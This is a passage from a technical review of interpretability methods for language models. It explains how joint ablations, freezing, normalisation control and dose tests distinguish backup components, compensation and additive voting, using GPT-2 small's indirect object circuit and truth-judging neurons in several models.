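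For this reason, experimenters also need to freeze components that they don't suspect of responding. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) zero-ablated one head while freezing four later heads that seemed to pass on its effect. In the fifth of the data most affected by dust, freezing these heads reduced the damage by 3.0%, while freezing four control heads from the same blocks increased it by 4.1%. Because the control heads changed the damage by more than the suspected heads did, the 3.0% reduction is weak evidence that the suspected heads passed on anything. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar control on heads that had barely responded, and they also checked the procedure by replacing intact outputs with identical copies.

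Freezing heads can also change how much an ablation removes. To match the damage across models, Gupta and colleagues sometimes weakened a head instead of removing it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the weakened head was downstream of some frozen heads, so freezing them changed its output. The contribution removed fell from 0.76 to 0.71 logits, which they detected only because they remeasured it in every condition.

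A large loss from freezing a component doesn't show that it is a backup either. When Gong and colleagues froze eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score, none of them known backups, the margin fell by 1.36 logits, more than twice as much as when they froze the backups. This may be because the group included negative name movers, which would normally subtract less once the name movers are missing. Freezing them would keep them subtracting at full strength.

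Freezing one component at a time can also miss a backup that has a backup of its own. Suppose B writes 2 when A is missing, and a later component C writes 2 when neither A nor B supplies the signal. If the experimenter ablates A and freezes B at 0, C switches on and the margin doesn't change. B's measured repair is zero, even though B did all the repair when it wasn't frozen. Freezing B and C together would reveal the loss from ablating A.

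## Which artefacts can imitate or hide an interaction, and how is a sound test designed?

Experimenters need to check that an interaction is real before searching for the component behind it. Normalisation, the choice of replacement value and differences between prompts can each make additive components appear to interact, or hide a real interaction.

### Normalisation

Suppose the running sum consists of two vectors at right angles, one of length 3 from component A and one of length 4 from component B. The sum has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives A a normalised share of 0.6 and B a share of 0.8. Removing A reduces the sum's length to 4, which raises B's share to 4/4 = 1. B seems to have compensated for A, although it writes the same vector as before.

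If the margin is the total of the two shares, this rescaling creates an interaction:

| Removed | Margin, divisor recalculated | Margin, divisor held at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | +0.6 | 0 |

A real running sum has many other contributions, so its divisor changes much less, but a small change can still matter. Rushing and Nanda derive its effect for a head whose removal nothing but the final normalisation can respond to. With σ for the intact divisor and σ′ for the divisor after ablation, their formula gives

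change in margin = (σ/σ′ − 1) · intact margin − (σ/σ′) · direct contribution removed

Suppose the intact margin is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the margin falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss because it enlarges the whole margin, not just the head's part. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the margin would have risen by about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, even on tokens where the head had been helping.

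They suggest that the divisor usually shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum. They checked this for another head in the same model, on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on every token with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resample ablation. If a component's output points against the rest of the sum, removing it lengthens the sum, which shrinks the other contributions and increases the damage.

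Estimates of how much normalisation matters seem to disagree widely:

| Study | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Logits restored by normalisation, as a share of the ablated head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Share of later components' response that rescaling explains | At most 4.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | Area under the curve for finding known backups, before and after holding normalisation fixed | 0.941 and 0.983 |

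The first figure is a share of the direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda's discussion presents it as a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and the network restores 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda also limited the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average, and this inflates the result. If normalisation restored 50% on half the tokens and made the loss 50% worse on the other half, the true average would be 0%, but the limited average would be 25%. They treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate. Gupta and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 XL do give a share of self-repair. Normalisation supplied 0.14 of the 0.97 logits, so its share was 14%.

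Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true. They altered one or two neurons and measured how the contributions of later neurons and other small components changed. Altering so few neurons probably changes the length of the running sum less than removing a whole head does. They also calculated each contribution as the difference between two margins from equally altered networks, which cancels much of any shift common to both. Both choices should make normalisation look less important than it does in Rushing and Nanda's experiment.

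The third result compares the known backups with the other heads. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their intact values, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had made many heads look more important after the name movers were removed, so it had mostly hidden the difference between the real backups and the other heads.

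Heads and MLPs also normalise the running sum before they use it, so holding only the last divisor fixed leaves some rescaling in place. An engineer who wants to know how badly a damaged model performs should leave the rescaling in, because it is a real consequence of the ablation. Researchers who want to know which components respond should measure the interaction with and without rescaling.

### The replacement value

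A head's replacement output has to be the same in the single and joint runs. In the first comparison of ablation methods, replacing one head's output removed 1.5 logits or 3.0, depending on the replacement. If an experimenter using resample ablation drew the 3.0 replacement for the single run and the 1.5 replacement for the joint run, the joint damage would be 1.5 logits too small, and two independent heads would look subadditive. Gong and colleagues avoided this by drawing one random replacement per head and using it both with and without the name movers.

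Even with consistent replacements, an interaction depends on how far they move the network from its normal state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show why by dividing a component's noising effect into two parts:

noising effect = pure effect + interaction with the rest of the network

Denoising measures the pure effect, so the interaction shows how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network also runs on the normal sentence.

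Two heads in the indirect object circuit show how misleading either effect can be by itself:

| Head | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, a name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 |
| 5.5, an induction head | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 |

Head 9.9 can do a lot alone, but removing it has little effect when everything else is intact. Head 5.5 does almost nothing alone, but it matters when the heads that depend on it also have their normal input. The signs here are the reverse of those in the damage formula.

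Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on this interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

δ_M is the change in the component's output between the normal and the corrupted sentence, and ‖δ_M‖ is the length of that change. δ_B is the corresponding change in everything that reaches later layers around the component. C is the maximum curvature of the later computation: the largest rate at which the slope of the margin changes as the running sum moves between its values in the four runs. If the two changes have lengths 2 and 3 and the curvature is at most 0.1, the interaction can't exceed 0.6 logits. If both changes are half as long, the limit falls to 0.15. When the researchers moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their normal to their corrupted values, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

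A corrupted sentence that closely resembles the normal one therefore tends to produce small interactions, whatever the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by noising effect and by pure effect, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.919 on the indirect object task when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used unrelated names. It was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. Two teams using different corrupted sentences could therefore reach different conclusions about how much the same heads interact.

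The prompt that most closely matches the original isn't necessarily the best source of replacement activations, because it may preserve the information the experimenter wants to remove. A sentence with swapped names still repeats a name, so patching from it is a weak test of the heads that detect the repetition. All four induction heads in the circuit fell outside the top 26 by noising effect when the names were swapped, but one of them, head 5.5, ranked second when the names were unrelated.

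The size of an interaction also depends on the kind of model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 toy transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into network weights. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and input. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the running sum, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on compiled models, where they know the right answer in advance. But a method that assumes additivity could pass this check and still fail on a trained model.

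For a trained model, the best check is to repeat the test with another replacement value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small (MLPs 0 to 3, numbered by layer). In their task, the model completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

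| Pair | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

All six signs agree, although the size of the last interaction falls by about a third. The negative interactions fit a chain in which later MLPs rely on earlier ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude from the positive interactions that MLP 2 partly compensates for MLP 1 and MLP 3. But MLP 2 comes before MLP 3, so it can't respond to MLP 3's removal. MLP 3 might respond to the removal of MLP 2, or a later component might saturate on what both MLPs write.

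Gong and colleagues compared a head's effects before and after removing the name movers, and found that this comparison was less sensitive to the replacement value than single ablation. Across four kinds of replacement, the area under the curve for finding the known backups ranged from 0.941 to 0.974, with zero ablation lowest.

### Noise, averages and ratios

An interaction is harder to measure precisely than a single effect because it uses four margins instead of two. If m stands for the margin and the subscripts show what has been removed, the damage formula becomes

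I(A,B) = m_A + m_B − m_AB − m_intact

If each margin has independent noise with variance v, a single effect has variance 2v and the interaction has variance 4v. The experimenter therefore needs twice as many measurements to estimate the interaction as precisely as the single effect. If the interaction is half as large as the single effect, the experimenter needs eight times as many to detect it equally clearly.

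The noise isn't independent across the four conditions if the experimenter runs them all on the same prompts. A network gives essentially the same output every time for the same prompt, so most of the noise comes from differences between prompts, and many of these cancel when the experimenter calculates the interaction for each prompt before averaging. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the indirect object circuit, all the other heads, and both together, on 1,000 sentence pairs. The 95% margins of error for the three damages were 0.14, 0.08 and 0.15 logits. If they had used different sentence pairs for each damage, the margin of error for the interaction would have been √(0.14² + 0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.22 logits. With the same pairs, it was only 0.08. Reaching that precision with different pairs would have taken more than seven times as many.

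Searching many pairs of components for interactions also produces false positives. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. If no pair interacted, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 515 of them. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.1 logits, chance alone would probably make the largest one nearly 0.4 logits, which would look like a strong interaction.

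In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) searched for single neurons that influence the answers of six medical language models, and calculated how many could have been selected by chance. They tested about 450 to 510 candidates per model. A candidate passed if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average for random neurons, which a neuron with no special influence would do about 2.3% of the time. Chance could therefore explain up to 18% of the selected neurons in four of the models and up to 27% in the worst case. Pair searches have many more candidates, so researchers should select pairs on one set of prompts and confirm them on another.

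A precise average can still describe very few prompts. If two heads have an interaction of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the average is zero, although the heads interact on every prompt. Effects also vary widely in trained models. For 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across sentences was larger than its average. More prompts would make the average more precise without reducing this variation, so researchers should also report how often an effect has each sign. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, removing all heads did less damage than removing only the circuit.

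Ratios cause trouble when the single effects add up to a small number. Shreyas and colleagues ablated attention heads and their selected neurons, separately and together, and divided the interaction by the sum of the two separate effects. The results for three of their models show the difficulty:

| Model | Sum of separate effects | Interaction | Interaction divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed-8B | 7.628 | −1.806 | −0.237 |
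| AFM-OpenMed | 0.180 | +0.122 | +0.678 |
| Meditron | 0.166 | −0.007 | −0.042 |

AFM-OpenMed has the largest ratio, although its interaction is only about a fifteenth the size of AlphaMed-8B's. An error of up to 0.1 in its sum could put the ratio anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.8. The sum can be small even when the separate effects are not, because effects of opposite sign cancel. In Meditron, ablating the heads had an effect of −0.234 and ablating the neurons +0.400, so they partly cancelled.

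Shreyas and colleagues warn against comparing these ratios. They measured each model only once and can't estimate the error, so they draw a conclusion only about AlphaMed-8B and base it on the interaction rather than the ratio. They describe the model's negative interaction as redundancy, in the sense of overlap. A chain in which the neurons take the heads' output as input would also produce a negative interaction.

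### A protocol for testing two components

This protocol also works for two groups of components if the experimenter treats each group as one component.

1. **Choose the components and the scale in advance.** Record which component comes first in the network, since only the later one can respond. Use the margin unless there is a reason not to, and decide how large an interaction would matter. If the pair came from a search, test it on new prompts.

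2. **Run all four conditions on the same prompts.** These are the intact network, A ablated, B ablated, and both ablated. Calculate the interaction for each prompt, then report the average, its margin of error and the share of prompts with each sign. Check the outputs of A and B in the joint run to make sure that both ablations worked, which is doubtful in the jet-tagger study.

3. **Vary the replacement value.** Compare mean ablation with resample ablation from sentences that lack the relevant information, and add zero ablation as a more extreme case. Keep each component's replacement the same in the single and joint runs. If the sign of the interaction changes, the result applies only to a particular replacement.

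4. **Hold normalisation fixed.** Repeat the ablations with every divisor at its intact value for that prompt. If the interaction disappears, rescaling probably caused it. With three replacement values, steps 2 to 4 take 19 runs per prompt: one intact run, and three ablated conditions with each replacement, with and without fixed normalisation. At the speed that Gong and colleagues report for GPT-2 small, 1,000 prompts would take about eight seconds.

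5. **Add matched random sets.** Removing many components at once may push a network so far from its normal state that it fails for reasons unrelated to their function. Ablate random components from the same layers that make a similar direct contribution, and calculate their interaction in the same way. If it is just as large, the original result isn't specific to A and B.

6. **Freeze the survivors.** If the interaction is positive but freezing the later component makes no difference, saturation further on is a likelier explanation than compensation by that component. Freeze other later components too, in case one of them responded.

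7. **Vary the dose.** Weaken the components by several amounts instead of only removing them completely, since step 2 tests a single level of damage.

8. **Repeat the test in other contexts.** Change the sentence template, the task and the model, and measure the interaction again with other components already ablated. A thousand sentences from one template give a precise result for that template, but they can't show whether the same components interact elsewhere. Gong and colleagues make a similar point about their own significance tests, which cover variation between prompts in one model and not variation between models or circuits.

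## Does compensation switch on at a threshold or grow in proportion?

Freezing a component shows how much it restores after the primary is fully ablated, but not how it would respond to a smaller disturbance. It might do nothing until the primary is badly weakened, or it might respond a little to every change in the primary's signal. Full ablation tests only one level of damage, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

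The small networks from earlier show the difference. The proportional compensator writes 1 − A/2 and the partial eraser writes −A/2. The threshold backup in this version writes nothing until A's output falls below 1, and then writes 1 − A.

| A's output | Threshold backup | Proportional compensator | Partial eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (intact) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
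| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 (ablated) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The threshold backup and the proportional compensator match in the top and bottom rows, the only ones a full ablation measures. Halfway down the table, the threshold backup writes 0 and the proportional compensator writes 0.5. On a graph, the threshold backup's curve is flat and then rises, while the proportional compensator and the eraser follow parallel straight lines. If the response is proportional, an experimenter can predict its full size from a mild test, because weakening A by a tenth raises B by 0.1, a tenth of the full response. If B is a threshold backup, it stays at 0 in the same test, so the experimenter can't detect the compensation.

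Transformers could contain either threshold or proportional compensation. An MLP neuron's activation function keeps its output near zero until its input is large enough, so the neuron can act as a switch. Over a short range of inputs, though, changes in its output are roughly proportional to changes in its input.

### Copy suppression

The idea that a component can compensate just by doing its usual work is older than systematic dose tests. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it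 kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

When name movers are missing, a negative head compensates because it has less of a copied prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the signal that two negative heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences about three unrelated names. Both heads normally attend more to the right name than to the wrong one, but after the replacement they attended to both names almost equally. When the researchers ablated the name movers in layer 9, the two negative heads supplied 39% of the net increase in later heads' contributions to the margin.

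Much of the rest came from backup heads, which raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it.

McDougall and colleagues also ran an early dose test, adding head 9.9's output, scaled by varying amounts, to the input that determines where the later heads attend. The more they added, the more the negative heads attended to the right name, even when they added only the part of the output that directly raises that name's logit. With that part alone, the backup heads' attention did not fall steadily, contrary to what they expected, so the backups must respond to something else in the name movers' output. The test measured attention, not contributions to the margin.

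Gong and colleagues tested the backups more directly by weakening the three name movers a quarter at a time. The average length of the eight backups' output had grown by 3.8% after the first step, 7.7% after the second and 11.4% after the third, compared with the 15% already seen after full removal. On average, their output grew in proportion to the loss, although the paper calls these heads dormant backups that wake up.

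### A scale for doses

Rushing and Nanda concluded from their single-dose ablations that self-repair is too noisy to follow simple rules, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that a simple rule appears once the experimenter controls the dose.

The researchers gave their true/false task to one model each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as the sport a person plays. The margin was the average logit of several spellings of the right answer minus the average logit of several spellings of the wrong answer. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model answered both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

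In each model they identified one or two neurons as the primary. Swapping their activations between the two statements lowered the margin by 53% to 57%. This overstates how much of the margin comes from these neurons, because a swap removes their signal and also inserts its opposite. If the effects are roughly linear, removing the signal alone would lower the margin by about half as much.

The experimenters could set a primary neuron to any value on a line between its two natural activations. With a for the activation on the current statement, a′ for the activation on the counterpart and m for their average:

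activation = m + dose · (a − a′) / 2

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, the scale looks like this:

| Dose | Activation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | Intact |
| +½ | 4 | Half the signal |
| 0 | 3 | Neutral, the same on both statements |
| −1 | 1 | Reversed, the value from the false statement |
| −3 | −3 | Far past reversal |

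The name can mislead, because a dose of +1 means no intervention, and the disturbance grows as the number falls.

### Where ordinary ablations land

Any replacement value v has a place on this scale:

dose = 2 (v − m) / (a − a′)

Zero ablation of the neuron above gives a dose of 2 · (0 − 3) / 4 = −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. On the false statement, a and a′ swap, so the dose is +1.5 and the same ablation exaggerates the signal.

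Mean ablation is milder on average, but its dose varies between pairs. If the neuron's average over the reference set is 3.5, the dose on this true statement is +0.25. On another pair, with activations of 3.4 and 3.0, the same replacement gives +1.5, because a fixed shift is a larger dose when the two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablations as far as 5.1 from neutral. They also put mean ablation of two name movers in GPT-2 small on an equivalent scale, where it fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of sentence pairs for head 9.6 and on 8% for head 9.9.

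When resample ablation draws from a balanced set of statements, about half the replacements come from statements of the same kind and leave the dose near +1, while the rest come from the other kind and put it near −1. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent noise in self-repair is variation in the dose. This is plausible for the true/false task, but they haven't tested it on the general text where Rushing and Nanda saw the noise.

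### Measuring a survivor at each dose

To measure how much a later component B contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Set the primary to the chosen dose on the true statement, run the model and record the margin.
2. Set the primary to the same dose on the false counterpart, run the model and record B's activation.
3. Repeat the run from step 1, but overwrite B's activation with the one from step 2.
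4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

They do the same with the statements swapped, and they normally dose both primary neurons if a model has two. The result is positive if B supports the right answer and negative if B opposes it. It includes everything that later components do with B's output, but a component that writes the same thing on both statements counts as contributing nothing.

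Before applying any dose, the researchers used only the weights to choose which components to measure. They picked neurons and similarly small parts of heads and MLPs whose output most strongly promotes or suppresses words for truth or falsehood, in English or another language. Of these, 81 came after a primary and could respond to it.

### The straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues propose that each of these components follows a straight line between doses of −1 and +1:

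contribution = own + slope · dose

"Own" is what the component contributes when the primary is neutral. The fit uses separate own values for true and false statements but one slope for both. Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral, which promotes the word "false", has an average own contribution of −0.39 logits and a slope of −0.40. It therefore contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the primary is neutral and about 0 when the primary is reversed. Like the partial eraser, it opposes the right answer less as the primary weakens.

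The researchers call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A relay passes on part of the primary's signal and loses that part when the primary weakens, like the later component in a partial chain. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the others had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be specific to components with legible truth words. In GPT-2 small, though, seven of the ten indirect object heads they could test this way also follow the law, and all seven are counterweights.

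The strongest counterweights respond similarly in versions of the four models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, so the coupling doesn't depend on that training.

The coupling is also visible in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that a primary writes aligns with the vectors that a later component uses to read the running sum, compared with 2,000 random components from the same layer. Better-aligned components tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports their view that the coupling exists before any ablation, but it doesn't favour a straight line over a switch, because a switch also has to read the primary's signal to react to its loss. Alignment predicted the size of a component's intact contribution about as well as it predicted the steepness of the slope, and it doesn't show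 whether the slope is positive or negative.

### How well do the data exclude a threshold?

The researchers fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²) at these new doses, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of the component's range.

A line can also score this well when compensation switches on at certain thresholds. Suppose a component contributes 0 at every dose from +1 down to 0 and then rises steadily to 1 at −1. The best line through the three fitted doses predicts 0.08 at +½ and 0.58 at −½, while the true values are 0 and 0.5. It misses by 8% of the range, and R² is 0.89. The scores are still evidence against later thresholds, because the same line would miss by 58% of the range at −½ if the component stayed at 0 until that dose.

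Comparing the line with other ways of predicting the half doses is more informative. Ahmad and colleagues tried both joining neighbouring doses with straight segments and drawing a quadratic curve through all three. The table gives each method's squared error relative to the line's, first calculated for the threshold just described and then for their data.

| Prediction | Threshold at dose 0 | Measured responses |
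|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Straight segments | 0 | 0.26 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.25 | 0.16 |

If the response bent sharply at neutral, the segments would fit perfectly and the quadratic would fit worse than the line. The quadratic fit the data best, so the typical response seems to bend smoothly. The most precisely measured components count most in these totals, so a few of the others could still have thresholds.

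Ahmad and colleagues also argue that the bend is small, since adding a quadratic term to the fit hardly changes the slope. This is weak evidence because the doses are symmetric around 0, so a quadratic term would barely change the slope however strong the bend was. The small misses at the half doses are better evidence that the bend is small.

### Past full reversal

The law covers only doses between −1 and +1. Below −1, Ahmad and colleagues report saturation, meaning that further disturbance changes the response less and less. Their measurements of individual neurons show that some responses become steeper before they flatten. The table lists each neuron's contribution in logits, averaged over true and false statements.

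| Neuron | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 38, 7088 | −1.07 | 0.54 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.97 |
| Qwen, layer 27, 13033 | −2.87 | −0.51 | 3.08 | 4.20 | 4.37 |
| Mistral, layer 31, 8773 | −0.76 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Mistral, layer 31, 13669 | −2.01 | −1.55 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

All four eventually level off. But neuron 13669 rises by only 0.46 between +1 and −1, then by 1.77 between −1 and −3, which looks much more like a threshold than a straight line. Among the components with much influence on the scores, it was also the only one whose half-dose results the line failed to predict (R² = −0.01).

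This doesn't prove that the neuron is a switch. At −3 the primaries have activations far outside their usual range, and the models' answers flip somewhere between −1 and −3, so the neuron may be responding to the changed answer rather than to the lost signal. The steep rise could also come from a later component that processes the neuron's output. Still, the region outside −1 to +1 matters for explaining earlier experiments, because many ordinary ablations land there and we can't assume that the straight-line law describes their effects.

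### Dosing two primaries together

Gemma, Qwen and Mistral each have two primary neurons, so Ahmad and colleagues could also dose each neuron separately. They report that at low doses, the survivors' response to dosing both primaries together was larger than the sum of their responses to dosing each alone. They note that the responses would add exactly if the two couplings were independent, and they attribute the excess to the signal that the undosed primary still carries in the separate tests.

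"Low" here still means a full reversal or more. In Mistral, the joint response exceeded the sum at −1 and −3. The Gemma figures show no excess even at −1, where the response averaged 0.34 for one primary, 0.13 for the other and 0.43 for both, slightly less than the sum of 0.47.

The explanation for Mistral also needs another step. If the survivors respond linearly to the total signal, an undosed primary that keeps its usual signal can't create an excess, because it doesn't change how much the response shifts. An excess would appear if the later primary strengthened its signal when the earlier one weakened. The survivors would then respond less to dosing the earlier primary alone, and dosing both would prevent this.

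A threshold would also produce an excess. Suppose two primaries each write 1, and a backup writes 1 minus their total but never less than 0. Removing either primary leaves a total of 1, so the backup writes 0, but removing both makes it write 1. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by freezing the later primary at its intact activation while dosing the earlier one. The separate responses would then add up to the joint one if the later primary's response had caused the excess, but would still fall short if the survivors had a threshold.

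### Passive release or compensation?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of an existing coupling, not a reaction to damage. But a counterweight, like the erasure circuit, changes its output, so it still compensates under the definition used here. Their evidence counts against a reserve that stays idle until something breaks, but not against compensation itself.

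"Release" also describes some counterweights better than others. For neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral, the own contribution is 0.095 and the slope is −0.093. According to the fitted line, the neuron contributes 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 when the primary is neutral and 0.188 when it is reversed. The neuron is almost exactly the proportional compensator, with no net opposition to release. Ahmad and colleagues would say that its opposition to the primary cancels a contribution it makes for other reasons. Gong and colleagues could just as well call it a dormant backup. Both descriptions fit the same line, so a component can contribute almost nothing in the intact model and still have no threshold.

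It is unclear how far the conclusion extends. Apart from the test on GPT-2 small, the evidence comes from one task and one position, the word that gives the verdict. The 81 components are a tiny and unusual sample from models with hundreds of thousands of neurons each. They were chosen because their connection to truth and falsehood was easy to interpret, so the sample may have missed switches whose output is harder to interpret, or backups spread across many weak components. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They call this genuine gating and accept that finding it would refute their account wherever it occurred.

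### What would show a true threshold

A component's average output can change gradually with the dose even if the component switches on abruptly for each statement. Suppose its output jumps from 0 to 1 on every statement, but the dose at which it jumps varies evenly between +1 and −1 across statements. The component is then on for a quarter of the statements at a dose of +½, half at 0 and three-quarters at −½, so its average output follows a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on averages over hundreds of statements, and the output lengths that Gong and colleagues report are also averages, so neither result rules out abrupt switching within individual prompts.

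Researchers looking for a threshold should therefore plot a separate curve for each prompt, with many small steps between the intact and neutral doses. They should plot the component's own output as well as its effect on the margin, because a later component that saturates can bend the effect curve even when the output changes smoothly. A real switch would produce a flat stretch followed by a rise, and a fitted curve with a sharp bend should predict the response at new doses near the threshold better than a line or a smooth curve.

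Freezing the component at its intact output provides another check. This should not change the margin while the component is still on the flat stretch, but it should increase the damage past the threshold. In a model with two primaries, the experimenter can also weaken one primary a lot or both slightly. If the component responds to the total signal, it should switch on at the same total either way.

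## What do joint ablations show in the indirect object circuit?

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is the most thoroughly tested case. Researchers have removed its heads singly, in pairs and in groups, frozen them, and gradually weakened them. The results show both voting and compensation, even among the eight heads called "backup" heads.

### How a joint ablation revealed the backups

To find which heads write directly to the output, Wang and colleagues first replaced each head's direct contribution, one head at a time, with the one from a sentence about three unrelated names. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the margin a lot, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name on average. When the researchers passed a name through these heads' weights, it was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the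 time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

These three heads seemed to produce the answer, yet knocking out all of them lowered the margin by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then looked for direct effects again in the damaged model. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang's team chose the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect now exceeded 2%, a threshold the team called arbitrary. This rule doesn't require a head's contribution to have grown after the knockout, so it could also select heads that were already contributing just as much before.

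Four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first mention of the repeated name and promotes that name, which is the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second mention and suppresses the name.

### Removing the heads in groups

Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout with zero ablation, using four samples of 96 sentences from a single template. The intact model's margin was 2.57 logits. The last column is calculated from the other two.

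| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Removing the name movers alone does 0.28 logits of damage, removing the backups alone does 0.30, and removing both does 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Once the name movers are gone, removing the backups does 1.02 logits of damage instead of 0.30. The damage from removing random sets of the same size was approximately additive.

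The first row is consistent with additive voting, but the rest of the network must also be compensating. The three name movers contribute 2.52 logits directly, so the rest of the network must restore almost 90% of that loss when they are ablated. If it restores a similar share of every loss, single and joint damages shrink by the same proportion and still add up.

Gong and colleagues also recorded where the margin came from before and after removing the name movers. The row for everything else is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total.

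| Source | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The backup heads tripled their contribution but supplied only half of the repair. The other half came from heads outside the list, which together went from lowering the margin to raising it. Rescaling by the final normalisation can't explain that reversal, because it can change the size of a negative total but not its sign.

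### How much of the backups' effect is a response?

Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their intact outputs, to separate the backups' response from what they were already contributing. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits. Removing the backups altogether, instead of freezing them, lowered the margin by 1.02, so the remaining 0.45 comes from outputs they would have produced anyway. As a group, the backups compensated and added votes in roughly similar amounts.

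By the same figures, the backups' response accounts for 0.57 of the +0.72 interaction. The other 0.15 arises because the backups' intact outputs contributed 0.30 with the name movers present and 0.45 without them. That part doesn't depend on the backups' response, so it must come from later components or normalisation.

These figures are approximate, since the freezing result varied by about 0.09 between samples of sentences. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37, so some random sets could cause as large a loss as the backups. The loss from freezing the backups is also only half of the 1.11-logit rise in direct contribution. This may be because head 11.10, which lowers the logit of the right name, has less to suppress when the backups in layer 10 are frozen, which offsets part of the loss.

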